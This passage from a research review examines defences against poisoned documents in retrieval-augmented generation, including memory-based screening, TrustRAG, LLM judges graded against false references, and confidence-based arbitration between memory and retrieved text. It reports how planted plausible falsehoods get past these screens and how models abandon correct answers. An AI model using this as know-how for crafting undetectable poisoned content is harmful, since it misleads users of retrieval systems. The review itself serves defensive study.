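With every model, Verify eliminated more correct answers than planted ones. Where it reduced planted answers, the models mostly declined to answer instead of answering correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving the planted answer to 247 questions, declining to answer 243 of them and answering 4 correctly. It also declined to answer 290 questions it had previously answered correctly from a true passage. This resembles the blocking default in the example, except that the models blocked true passages at least as readily as false ones.

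Verify also performed badly on the older events, largely because its prompt told the model to use the passage as the primary basis for its decision. GPT-5.1's rate of planted answers rose from 43% to 75%, and o4-mini's rose from 34% to 87%, mostly because the models abandoned right answers. To separate the effect of this instruction from that of the check, Lai and Huang used 902 of the newer questions to test a version that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. This version raised the rate of planted answers above the baseline in all five models that received it. The rate under Verify was 2 to 18 points lower than under this version. The check therefore seems to have helped a little, while the instruction to trust the passage did harm. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate either part.

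Another prompt, Knowledge-Anchor, resembles the internal-passage method but instructs the model to keep its own answer whenever the passage conflicts with it. Lai and Huang tested it with o4-mini on the same 902 questions. The model gave the planted answer 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.3% under the baseline prompt. Having the model answer from memory first gave no protection, presumably because it could produce so few correct answers that way.

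The models in these experiments saw only one passage per question, so they could not compare it with other documents, and they had no information about its source. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and classified the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of its classifications in a sample of 200, but nobody checked them by hand.

### Competent where it is least needed

A model that screens documents from memory is reliable only if its memory is correct, in which case it could have answered the question without retrieval. Memory-based screening would therefore work worst on the questions where retrieval is most needed.

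The screen can still help on questions the model knows. GPT-4.1-mini gave the planted answer to 74% of the older questions that it had answered correctly without a passage, so blocking those passages would have preserved many right answers. Turning off retrieval for those questions would also have preserved them. A system could retrieve documents only when the model can't answer, which would cost less, but then the screen would have no correct answer in memory to check the documents against.

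Jung and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of retrieval remains when a model has no relevant memory. They used TrustRAG, which clusters the retrieved documents before comparing them with an internal passage. They ran it on NeoQA, a benchmark whose news articles describe invented events and people. NeoQA's makers released it in encrypted form to keep it out of training data. The test used 1,157 questions, 1,440 articles and Llama-3.1-8B as the answering model, with five documents retrieved per question. For comparison, they ran the same model on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. Neither test included an attacker.

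| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without retrieval | 3.28% | 37.20% |
| Accuracy with retrieval, no defence | 29.13% | 49.10% |
| Accuracy with retrieval and TrustRAG | 5.79% | 43.70% |
| Retrieved documents that TrustRAG removed | 91.48% | 12.78% |

On NeoQA, which covers material the model had never seen, retrieval raised accuracy by about 26 points, but only 2.5 of those points remained with TrustRAG running. On HotpotQA, retrieval added about 12 points, and 6.5 remained. Someone who tested only on HotpotQA would see accuracy fall by 5.4 points and might accept that loss for better security, without learning that the same defence would remove almost all of the benefit of retrieval on unfamiliar material.

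The result fits the objection, but it doesn't show that missing knowledge caused the loss, because Jung and colleagues don't report separate results for the clustering and knowledge stages. Their other measurements suggest that clustering caused most of the loss on NeoQA. Raising the clustering stage's similarity threshold from the default of 0.88 to 0.99 reduced the share of documents removed from 91% to 64% and increased accuracy from 5.8% to 12.6%. At that setting, TrustRAG kept about 36% of the documents and about 36% of the accuracy that retrieval had added. If the knowledge stage had also been rejecting a lot of true information, accuracy should have recovered less.

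A likely explanation is that NeoQA's small collection contains many articles about the same invented events. Legitimate articles about one event resemble each other, as copies of a planted document do, so the clustering stage may wrongly flag them as an attack. The model may also have written "I don't know" as its internal passage and accepted the remaining documents, as it would under the passing default.

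On HotpotQA, by contrast, TrustRAG removed only 13% of the documents but lost 45% of the accuracy that retrieval had added. The model may have relied on false memories over true documents, which is more likely on a benchmark about real people and places. Another possible cause is that each HotpotQA question requires several documents, so removing one can make the rest insufficient. Running the knowledge stage alone on both benchmarks would help distinguish these explanations.

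Under Jung and colleagues' new poisoning attack, TrustRAG's accuracy on HotpotQA was 33.8%, lower than the 37.2% the model achieved with no documents. The attack succeeded on 29% of HotpotQA questions and 23% of NeoQA questions. Accuracy on NeoQA was 9.1%, higher than without an attacker. TrustRAG removed only 55% of the documents in the NeoQA test, perhaps because the planted texts made the retrieved set more varied. No threshold the researchers tried both kept the attack's success rate below 20% and raised accuracy without an attacker above 5%.

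### Rejecting a claim without knowing the answer

Contrary to the objection, a screen can use more than the model's answer to the question. A model can sometimes recognise that a claim is impossible even when it doesn't know the right answer. Suppose the hobbyist's page says that Queen Victoria opened Velmere's tramway in 1921. A model that has never encountered Velmere can still reject the page if it knows that Victoria died in 1901.

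Partial knowledge can also help with questions that have several steps. To say where the engineer of Velmere's tramway was born, a model needs to know who the engineer was and where that person was born. Suppose it knows each step with probability 0.6, independently of the other. It can then answer 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of such questions from memory, which is close to Llama-3.1-8B's score on HotpotQA. If a poisoned document falsifies one of the two steps, the model has a 60% chance of knowing that step, so it could detect the falsehood on 60% of the questions, including 24% that it couldn't answer. For two-step questions, this extra share is p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of knowing a step, and it is never more than 25%.

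This advantage depends on the document stating the false step. If a planted page only names a country of birth, the model has no intermediate claim to check. The screen also has to compare individual claims, because a rule based only on the final answer would ignore what the model knows about the steps. SeCon-RAG extracts entities and relations from each document, which could in principle allow that comparison.

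The evidence that models can screen passages without knowing the answer is weaker than the argument for it. Lai and Huang tested a prompt that warned of deliberately misleading passages and told the model to trust its own knowledge over the passage. On older questions that the models didn't know, the prompt reduced how often they gave the planted answer by 9.5 to 23 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate, for example, fell from 76% to 54%. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point across all the older questions, so the models weren't just rejecting more passages regardless of whether they were true.

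The model may have recognised falsehoods without knowing the answer, or it may have fallen back on its own errors. The group includes questions on which the model already had a wrong answer, and the prompt encouraged it to keep that answer. Replacing the attacker's error with the model's lowers the rate of planted answers but leaves the user no better informed. The newer events provide a cleaner test because the models knew so little about them. On those questions, the warning lowered o4-mini's rate of planted answers from 82% to 75%, but it also lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. The model could answer about 10% of the newer questions from memory, and those alone might account for the improvement.

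Kadotani and colleagues tested models on single sentences, without any documents. They started with 26,803 sentences based on Wikipedia, covering 41 kinds of relation, such as a person's place of birth or a product's manufacturer. For each sentence, a model wrote a true paraphrase and a plausible false version with one phrase changed. The same model then classified each sentence as containing misinformation or not. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified 22% of the false sentences when it answered directly and 58% when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4 Turbo's results were almost the same, at 23% and 58%, while Llama 3.1 70B identified 52% and 69%.

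GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision and recall imply that its false-positive rate also rose, from about 4% to 11%, but the sum of its miss rate and false-positive rate fell from about 82% to 53%. Step-by-step reasoning therefore did more than make the model more likely to reject claims. In the published example, the model went through the sentence about the musician part by part, identified him as Scottish, and on that basis rejected the claim that he came from Ireland. Kadotani and colleagues think that models often fail to use information they have learned when they answer only yes or no, although in this example the model also gave the right verdict that way.

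Success in this test depended heavily on how much the model was likely to know. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of false statements about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. Kadotani and colleagues sorted the sentences into 20 groups by the Wikipedia page views of the things mentioned, and found a rank correlation of 0.57 between page views and the share of falsehoods caught. These results support the objection more than the reply, though the test put the reply at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the models to avoid obviously false sentences.

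A model can reject a true statement even when the facts it has memorized are nearly right. In one of the errors, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a true sentence stating that Dodge made the Nitro, a small SUV, from 2007 to the 2012 model year, because it had memorized production dates of 2006 to 2011. Kadotani and colleagues attribute the mistake to misinformation in the training data, but both sets of dates could be correct, because car makers often start building a car the year before its model year.

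The models in that study are several generations old. Newer ones should store more facts, which would move some questions from the unknown group to the known group. That wouldn't help with private records or events after a model's training cutoff, and an ordinary false date would still look plausible.

Attackers also have no need to write impossible claims. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, studied how difficult machine-written misinformation appears to verify. They had seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce misleading articles on 60 topics in fields such as health, politics and finance. Each model worked with seven prompting methods, and for every topic it had to invent one article and distort another that was originally factual, which gave 5,880 test cases. A language model rated the articles from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

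- how specific and checkable the claims are
- how much harm could follow if people believed them
- how authoritative the cited sources appear
- how closely the article resembles real journalism
- how much work it would take to verify

Two people independently rated 100 of the articles as a standard for the automated ratings. The overall score is the average of the five ratings, multiplied by the share of requests that produced a valid article and by the share that the model didn't refuse. A high score therefore reflects both how often a model writes misinformation when asked and how hard the result is to check.

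Having an AI agent check high-scoring articles with web search cost between 3 and 169 times as much as producing them. Some articles attributed invented claims to real institutions and government agencies, and the agent couldn't settle those claims without an expert or unpublished data. A screen that looks for impossible statements would be unlikely to reject such an article.

The ratings describe how a text appears to someone deciding what to check, so they don't predict which falsehoods a particular model will catch. Specific, checkable claims raise a text's rating, but they are also the easiest for a model to compare with what it learned in training, if it learned the relevant facts. Even a larger model probably couldn't check a claim about unpublished records this way, because the facts were never in its training data.

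## How a judge behaves when a text contradicts what it believes

When a retrieved document contradicts an answer the screening model has in memory, the model can favor its memory, which means rejecting corrections as well as poisoned documents, or defer to the document and let both through. Researchers have found both tendencies, sometimes in the same model.

### Grading against a false answer key

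The most detailed recent evidence that models follow their memory rather than the text comes from work on LLM-as-a-judge, in which a language model grades or classifies texts in place of a human. Researchers often test a question-answering system by giving a judge a question, a reference answer and the system's answer (the candidate), then asking whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines what thirteen judges do when the reference is false.

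The researchers took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure), and about 450 from FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. They then replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. In a random swap, the new reference was the answer to another question in the same set and had the same type, such as a person or a number. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. The researchers kept only the false references that conflicted with the judges' own knowledge. GPT-4o wrote one candidate answer to match each reference, and human annotators checked the results.

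In a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the random swap replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell. Swapping gives four pairings of reference and candidate.

| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

The last two verdicts are right because the judge's task is to grade by the reference, however absurd it is.

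Let rᵢᵒ be the original reference for question qᵢ and rᵢˢ the swapped one, and let cᵢᵒ and cᵢˢ be the matching candidates. With N questions, accuracy under reference type a, where a is either o or s, is

ACCᵃ = (1/2N) · Σᵢ Σ_b I[ the verdict on (qᵢ, rᵢᵃ, cᵢᵇ) is right ],

where b takes both values, o and s, and I is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The Reference-Polarity Accuracy Gap (RPAG) is the difference between the two accuracies, ACCᵒ − ACCˢ. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero.

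The largest gaps were on SciQ with random swaps. The table covers six of the thirteen judges. Its last two columns split the swapped-reference cases by candidate.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Rejects the true candidate, as instructed | Accepts the false candidate, as instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
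| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |

The last two columns should average to the swapped-reference accuracy. For the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, they average 84.5% instead of the published 85.2%, and the paper has a few similar small mismatches.

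GPT-4o's accuracy was near 50% because it rejected about 86% of the candidates, whether or not they matched the false reference, rather than because it was guessing. A judge that graded purely from memory would have scored close to zero, because it would have accepted every true candidate and rejected every false one. GPT-4o behaved more as if a candidate had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. The smaller Qwen reasoning model made the opposite error and accepted most candidates that agreed with either. Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to grading from memory, accepting 77% of the true candidates that contradicted the reference.

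### Newer judges and reasoning models

Lee and colleagues conclude that current judges have a fundamental limitation that larger models don't overcome. Their size comparisons support the claim about larger models. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the gap grew from 24 points for Qwen-2.5-7B to 30 for Qwen-2.5-32B, and from 24 points for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 to 29 for the 30-billion-parameter version.

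GPT-5's results suggest that this weakness is not a fundamental limitation of language models. Its gap was at most 2.8 points on every question set with both kinds of swap, and zero on PopQA with plausible swaps. On SciQ, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 14 points, compared with 49 for the ordinary version. Training a model to reason before it answers seems to have helped more than adding parameters, although the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model still lost 40 points. The study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of reasoning, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. Still, the weakness was severe in most of the judges from 2024 and 2025 and nearly absent from the strongest one tested. The study included no models released in 2026.

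The problem also seems to be much rarer with ordinary references. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a study of how models handle ambiguous questions, used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. The researchers checked 30 of the verdicts by hand and found one error, in which the judge ignored the reference and used its own knowledge. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference was based on the assumption that the user wanted to know who played the girl in the 2003 film. The judge accepted an answer that the boy and girl are unnamed characters, which is true under a more obvious reading of the question.

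### How belief affects the verdict

To test whether the judges' own knowledge caused the errors, Lee and colleagues ran a control in which the swapped reference matched what the judge believed. They had each judge answer the questions, selected those where its answer differed from the original reference, and used that answer as the new reference. On NQ-Open the gap nearly disappeared. The judges could therefore grade against a replaced reference, and the errors came from references that contradicted what they believed.

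The control is imperfect because, on these questions, the original reference contradicts the judge's answer. If every contradiction lowered accuracy, the judges should have been less accurate with the original references, reversing the earlier difference between the two conditions. The gap was small, which suggests that the judges more readily followed a contradicting reference on questions they had answered wrongly, perhaps because they were less confident in those answers. Some of the contradictions may also have been slight. In one published example, the original reference for the separation of church and state was "separationism", and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism".

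A second test compared famous and obscure names. Every judge had a larger gap when the false reference was one of the 50 most-viewed people in PopQA, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was one of the 50 least-viewed. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges have stronger associations with famous people, so the conflict is more direct. For example, a judge with information about Dwayne Johnson can easily reject the claim that he played the Elephant Man, even if it can't reliably identify who did. It has much less basis for rejecting a completely unfamiliar name.

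The judges also resisted more when the question concerned a fact that never changes than when it concerned one that changes quickly. Lee and colleagues think that models hold beliefs about changing facts less firmly. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a keynote lecture, reports the opposite pattern in experiments where models answered questions after being given a conflicting passage. Of the features tested, which included the fact's popularity, a fact's tendency to change was the strongest and most consistent predictor that the passage would fail to persuade the model.

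The two experiments use different tasks and measure resistance differently, and one of them counted disputed facts as changeable along with dated ones. Neither result establishes how a screen would treat a document that updates an old fact, and such documents are among the most valuable that retrieval can supply.

### Changing the instructions

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, using GPT-4o. In the "direct" prompt, they told the judge to base its verdict only on the reference. They also tried giving it worked examples with swapped references, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and taking a majority vote over several step-by-step answers. The table gives the gap between original and swapped references in percentage points.

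| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| Direct | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 26.6 |
| Step by step | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 17.8 |
| Step by step, with voting | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 39.6 | 11.8 |

The direct prompt narrowed the gap in every column but left most of it. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap with plausible swaps and increased it with random swaps on every set except PopQA. The researchers read 50 random-swap cases that the judge got right under the standard prompt but wrong when it reasoned step by step. In all 50, the judge used outside knowledge in its reasoning. In the Mowgli case, for instance, it wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate repeated the error, and that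 the answer should be Shere Khan.

GPT-4o did worse when it reasoned, which is odd because the models trained to reason did better. Writing out the steps helps a model recall what it knows, as in the tests by Kadotani and colleagues, but a judge also has to avoid using that knowledge when the task doesn't call for it. Reasoning models may be better at following the instruction, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this directly, and they ran the prompt comparison only on GPT-4o.

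They suggest fine-tuning judges on examples in which the right verdict contradicts the model's knowledge. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, provide some indirect support for training judges rather than only prompting them. They fine-tuned four models on 943 examples to write a verdict on each retrieved document before answering or refusing. Every fine-tuned model scored at least 0.83 on a 0-to-1 measure that combines precision and recall for refusals, while no untuned model scored above 0.43 with any of three prompts. But they studied disagreements among documents and excluded conflicts with the model's memory, so the same training may not change how a model treats a text that contradicts what it knows.

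### From grading to screening

In grading, the operator has chosen the reference as the standard, so ignoring it is an error. A screening model has no such standard, because the retrieved document is what it has to check. GPT-4o made a grading error when it rejected Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, but an operator would want that behavior in screening. A high gap could therefore indicate a useful tendency to reject false text, and GPT-5's low gap could indicate a tendency to accept whatever the prompt supplies.

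The ranking of judges can't simply be reversed for screening, though. GPT-5 followed an instruction to use the reference, and it might follow an instruction to distrust a document equally well. The grading study measured how models behave when their knowledge conflicts with their instructions, whereas a screening prompt can tell the model to use its knowledge. The judges were also comparing short answers, while a screening model reads passages that contain arguments and details. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to question-answering evaluation.

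A judge's tendency to resist text that contradicts its beliefs hurts its grading when the text is right and the judge is wrong. The random and plausible swaps don't measure this effect, because they all set a false reference against the judge's knowledge. The control with matching beliefs suggests the effect may be modest, since the judges graded about as well when a true reference contradicted their own answer. That result would be stronger evidence if the paper also gave the accuracies behind the gap.

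GPT-4o accepted the matching false candidate much more often when the swap was plausible than when it was random. The rates were 60.5% and 14.0% on SciQ, 71% and 27% on NQ-Open, and 80% and 35% on FreshQA. An attacker has good reason to choose a plausible falsehood, so the results for random swaps probably overstate how well models would resist a poisoned document.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that plausible falsehoods are harder to screen out. GPT-4o may have recognised that a plausible reference was false and still followed its instructions because the answer wasn't absurd. All the judges had rejected these answers when asked about them directly, so they had at least some ability to recognise them as false. A direct test would present the same falsehoods as retrieved documents and ask the model which to block.

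### Giving up a correct answer

When models answer questions instead of grading, they often make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer because a retrieved text contradicts it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured this with 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first from memory, then with a document that contained either the true answer or an altered one. The researchers multiplied numerical answers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly, greatly or comically.

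They counted only cases in which either the model's own answer or the document was right, but not both. The table gives the results for all six models.

| Model | Kept its correct answer against a false document | Adopted the false document's answer | Adopted a true document's answer after being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
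| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

In the remaining cases, the model mostly gave a third answer. Only two of the six models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, overrode their correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, although the study's summary gives this rate for models in general. When a true document contradicted a model's wrong answer, the model kept its answer only 4% to 7% of the time.

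Both studies tested GPT-4o. As a judge, it rejected most false answers from random swaps even when they matched the reference, but it accepted most of the plausible ones. As an answering model, it adopted 61% of false answers from documents when its own answer had been correct. The questions, falsehoods and tasks all differed between the studies, and any of these differences could help explain the contrast with the random swaps. The second study's standard prompt told the model to use the document to answer the question. When the researchers told GPT-4 to use its judgement as well, it followed documents less often, and its confidence in its own answer had a larger effect on whether it followed them.

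The models resisted large errors more than small ones. In one question, the true maximum daily dose of olanzapine was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It adopted a false dose of 45 mg from the document but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg or 3 mg. This matches the difference between plausible and random swaps in the grading study, although the models here were not instructed to accept a stated reference as the standard. False documents framed as updates also remained influential in tests by Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*.

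Adding four more documents on related subjects made the models less dependent on the altered one. GPT-4o adopted false answers 38% of the time, down from 58%. Claude Opus improved less, from 29% to 24%, and its adoption of answers from true documents fell from 90% to 78%. The extra text protected the models partly by making them rely less on any single document.

### One text or two

An earlier paper, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), explains part of the disagreement between results. Xie, Zhang and colleagues asked eight models to answer questions and write supporting passages from memory. They kept only the questions where the passage supported the answer and the model repeated that answer after reading its passage. They then created passages that contradicted these answers in two ways.

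The older method replaced the answer wherever it appeared in the model's passage and left the rest unchanged. One altered passage said that London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument. Models usually kept their own answers when they read such passages. The second method had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting a different answer, and the models then mostly gave up their own. Earlier findings that models keep their memorized answers had come largely from the first kind of passage, whose contradictions made it easy to reject.

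To measure how often a model kept its answer, Xie and colleagues used the memorisation ratio,

M = f_m / (f_m + f_c),

where f_m is the number of times the model chose the answer from memory and f_c the number of times it chose the opposing one. The table gives the ratio on PopQA for different mixtures of supporting and opposing passages.

| Passages in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
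| Two opposing | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| One supporting, two opposing | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| One supporting, one opposing | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| Two supporting, two opposing | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| Two supporting, one opposing | 86.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 nearly always accepted the opposing answer when no passage supported its own. When each side had one passage, it chose its own answer about twice as often as the opposing one. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and it was stronger for questions about popular subjects.

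This result helps explain why an internal passage, written from the model's own memory, protects a RAG system. TrustRAG and Astute RAG put that passage in the prompt beside the retrieved documents, so a prompt that would have presented only one side now contains conflicting text. The models also tended to follow the side with more passages, which fits Astute RAG's weakness against five planted documents.

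The same bias applies even when the model's memory is wrong. GPT-4 answered 49% of the original PopQA questions incorrectly, and the researchers deliberately kept wrong answers in the experiment. In one example, a model gave the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal* from memory. A model that favoured its own passage would have rejected the opposing one, which correctly named Otto Preminger.

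The order of the passages also mattered. Given one passage supporting its own answer and one contradicting it, Llama 2 7B kept that answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last. ChatGPT was slightly more likely to follow whichever passage came first, while order had almost no effect on GPT-4. A designer who adds an internal passage would therefore need to test its position in the prompt, at least with smaller models.

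*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile these results. It compares a 2021 experiment, in which models kept their own answers 47% of the time after simple name substitutions, with Xie and colleagues' finding that models followed coherent passages 96% of the time, and attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. It treats prompts that make memory and documents compete directly as a separate regime, in which confirmation bias appears. In another experiment, models given 50 to 100 passages kept their own answers less than 3.6% of the time, which the paper attributes to the amount of text overwhelming what the model recalls.

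Newer answering models still have this problem. The same paper cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks meant to draw on its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when highly plausible text contradicted that knowledge. GPT-5.1 also gave up many correct answers in the tests by Lai and Huang. GPT-5's reliability as a grader and these failures may both arise because recent models give great weight to whatever text the prompt supplies. No study has yet tested one model on both grading and answering with the same questions.

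### Comparing confidence in memory and in the text

A screening model would do better if it relied on its memory when the remembered answer was probably right and on the document otherwise. A simple way to attempt this is to ask for it in the prompt. One of Lai and Huang's prompts told the model to weigh the passage against its own knowledge and to prefer its knowledge if the passage seemed incomplete or possibly wrong. The model still decides how much to trust each, and a developer can't inspect or adjust that decision.

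Token probabilities give a more explicit measure of a model's confidence. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each a probability. Wu and colleagues averaged these probabilities over the model's answer from memory and found that the higher the average, the less likely the model was to adopt the document's answer. The slope ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 across subjects and models. Confidence therefore affected the models' choices, but even at the steepest slope, raising the average probability from 0 to 1 would lower the chance of adoption by only 45 percentage points.

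They then had the model answer once without the document and once with it, and the system kept the answer with the higher average probability. The two sets of probabilities had very different distributions, so the researchers also tried comparing percentiles. Suppose a model answers from memory that Velmere's tramway opened in 1904, with an average probability of 0.70, and answers 1921 after reading the hobbyist's page, with 0.95. If the system compares the raw probabilities, it selects 1921. But if 0.70 is higher than 80% of the model's answers from memory, and 0.95 is higher than only 30% of its answers with documents, the system selects 1904 when it compares percentiles.

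| Model and method | Accuracy | Context bias | Prior bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no correction | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o, raw probabilities | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o, percentiles | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5, no correction | 53.9% | 31.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5, percentiles | 70.1% | 11.0% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3, no correction | 50.0% | 26.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3, percentiles | 64.9% | 11.1% | 18.8% |

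Context bias means adopting a false document over a correct memory, and prior bias means keeping a wrong memory over a true document. The percentile method improved accuracy by about 14 to 16 points. To check that the probabilities contributed to this gain, Wu and colleagues randomly replaced GPT-4o's answers with its memory answers until prior bias reached 8.5%, the same as with the percentile method. Accuracy was only 57.5%, so the probabilities did help identify which answer was right.

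The gain depends on how often documents are false. The biases in this table are half the rates in the earlier one (30.4% instead of 60.8% for GPT-4o), which implies that they are shares of an even mixture of false and true documents. Doubling them gives the rates within each group. For GPT-4o, the percentile method cut errors with false documents by about 39 points and added about 13 points of errors with true ones. If f is the share of these conflicts in which the document is the false side, the method reduces the total only if

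39f > 13(1 − f),

which means that f must be greater than about 25%. In a system that is rarely attacked, most conflicts arise because the model is wrong or out of date, and the correction would then do more harm than good. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test contains far more errors than ordinary retrieval would.

Even perfect use of confidence has a limit. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) defines situated faithfulness as the ability to answer correctly whether the supplied text is true or false, and scores it as

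SF = (Acc_t + Acc_f) / 2,

where Acc_t is accuracy with true texts and Acc_f is accuracy with false ones. With a false text, the model has only its memory to fall back on, so Acc_f can't exceed closed-book accuracy p, and the highest possible score is (1 + p)/2. Llama-3.1-8B, with its closed-book accuracy of 37% on HotpotQA, could score at most about 69% there, however well it weighed the evidence.

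Other methods use the model's confidence while it is writing. Context-aware decoding computes the probability of each next token with and without the retrieved text, then favours tokens that the text makes more likely. Later versions adjust how strongly they favour these tokens according to how far the two sets of probabilities differ, or how uncertain the model is. Researchers developed context-aware decoding to stop models ignoring good documents, so it would strengthen a document's influence whether the document is true or false.

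Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare documents with each other instead. For each document dᵢ, the model is asked whether the text contains enough information to answer question x. Its confidence in the document is

qᵢ = P(yes | x, dᵢ) / [P(yes | x, dᵢ) + P(no | x, dᵢ)].

The system adds a second score, which is high when the document leads to one clear next token and low when it leaves many possibilities open. It favours documents with high totals and steers away from those with low totals. This method had the best average results of those the researchers compared, with the largest gains on questions about invented company facts that no model could have memorised.

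Neither score measures truth. The hobbyist's page on Velmere gives a direct answer, so it would get a high qᵢ, perhaps higher than the council history that mentions the tramway in passing. The false documents in the researchers' new test set also contained hints of uncertainty, such as tentative phrasing, that an attacker would have no reason to include. These hints could have helped the model avoid the false documents.

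*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes that a system should give both the remembered and the retrieved answer, attach a learned confidence to each fact the model states from memory, and make its trust in the retrieved text an explicit setting. A simplified calculation shows why that setting matters. Let c be the probability that the model's memory is right and t the probability that the document is right, and suppose that their errors are independent. If the two disagree, the odds that memory is the correct side are

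c(1 − t) : t(1 − c).

Memory is the better choice exactly when c, the model's confidence in its own answer, is greater than t, the share of documents in the collection that are accurate. If the model is 70% sure of 1904 and a page gives 1921, the page's date is about eight times as likely to be correct when 95% of documents are accurate. If only half are accurate, 1904 is more than twice as likely to be correct as 1921.

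An operator could estimate t by checking a sample of documents, but that average is misleading when an attacker targets particular questions. A collection can be 99.9% accurate while the top result for a targeted question is a false page the attacker planted. A screen that used the average would almost always accept the planted page over the model's own memory, while one set up for an attack on every question would reject most of the corrections that retrieval is meant to provide.

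## Preference for the model's own and other machine-written text

A screening model's verdict may depend on who or what wrote a document as well as on what the document claims. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. It could affect any screen that compares retrieved documents with a passage the model wrote from its own knowledge. A broader bias towards machine-written text would also help attackers, who can have a language model write a false page.

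Most studies of self-preference use language models as judges to compare chatbot answers or summaries. These studies measure the bias more carefully than the few studies of retrieval, but they deal less with facts.

### Separating bias from quality

A judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time may be biased, or it may simply write better answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes to separate the two. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person compared answers from two models. Eight of those models then acted as judges. For a pair of answers numbered 0 and 1, let Y be the answer the person preferred, Y′ the one the judge preferred, and S the one the judge wrote. Then

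Bias = P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1).

A judge's self-preference score is how often it agrees with people who preferred its answer, minus how often it agrees with people who preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers and 42.5% of the votes against them, so its score was 0.52, the highest of the eight models. Three older open models had slightly negative scores, so they underrated their own answers.

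Using human votes doesn't fully remove the effect of answer quality on the bias score. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. If its answer were actually better in 95% of pairs, and people voted for the worse answer 10% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes against it, because most votes against it would be mistakes. An unbiased judge would therefore get a bias score of 0.67, the difference between those two rates.

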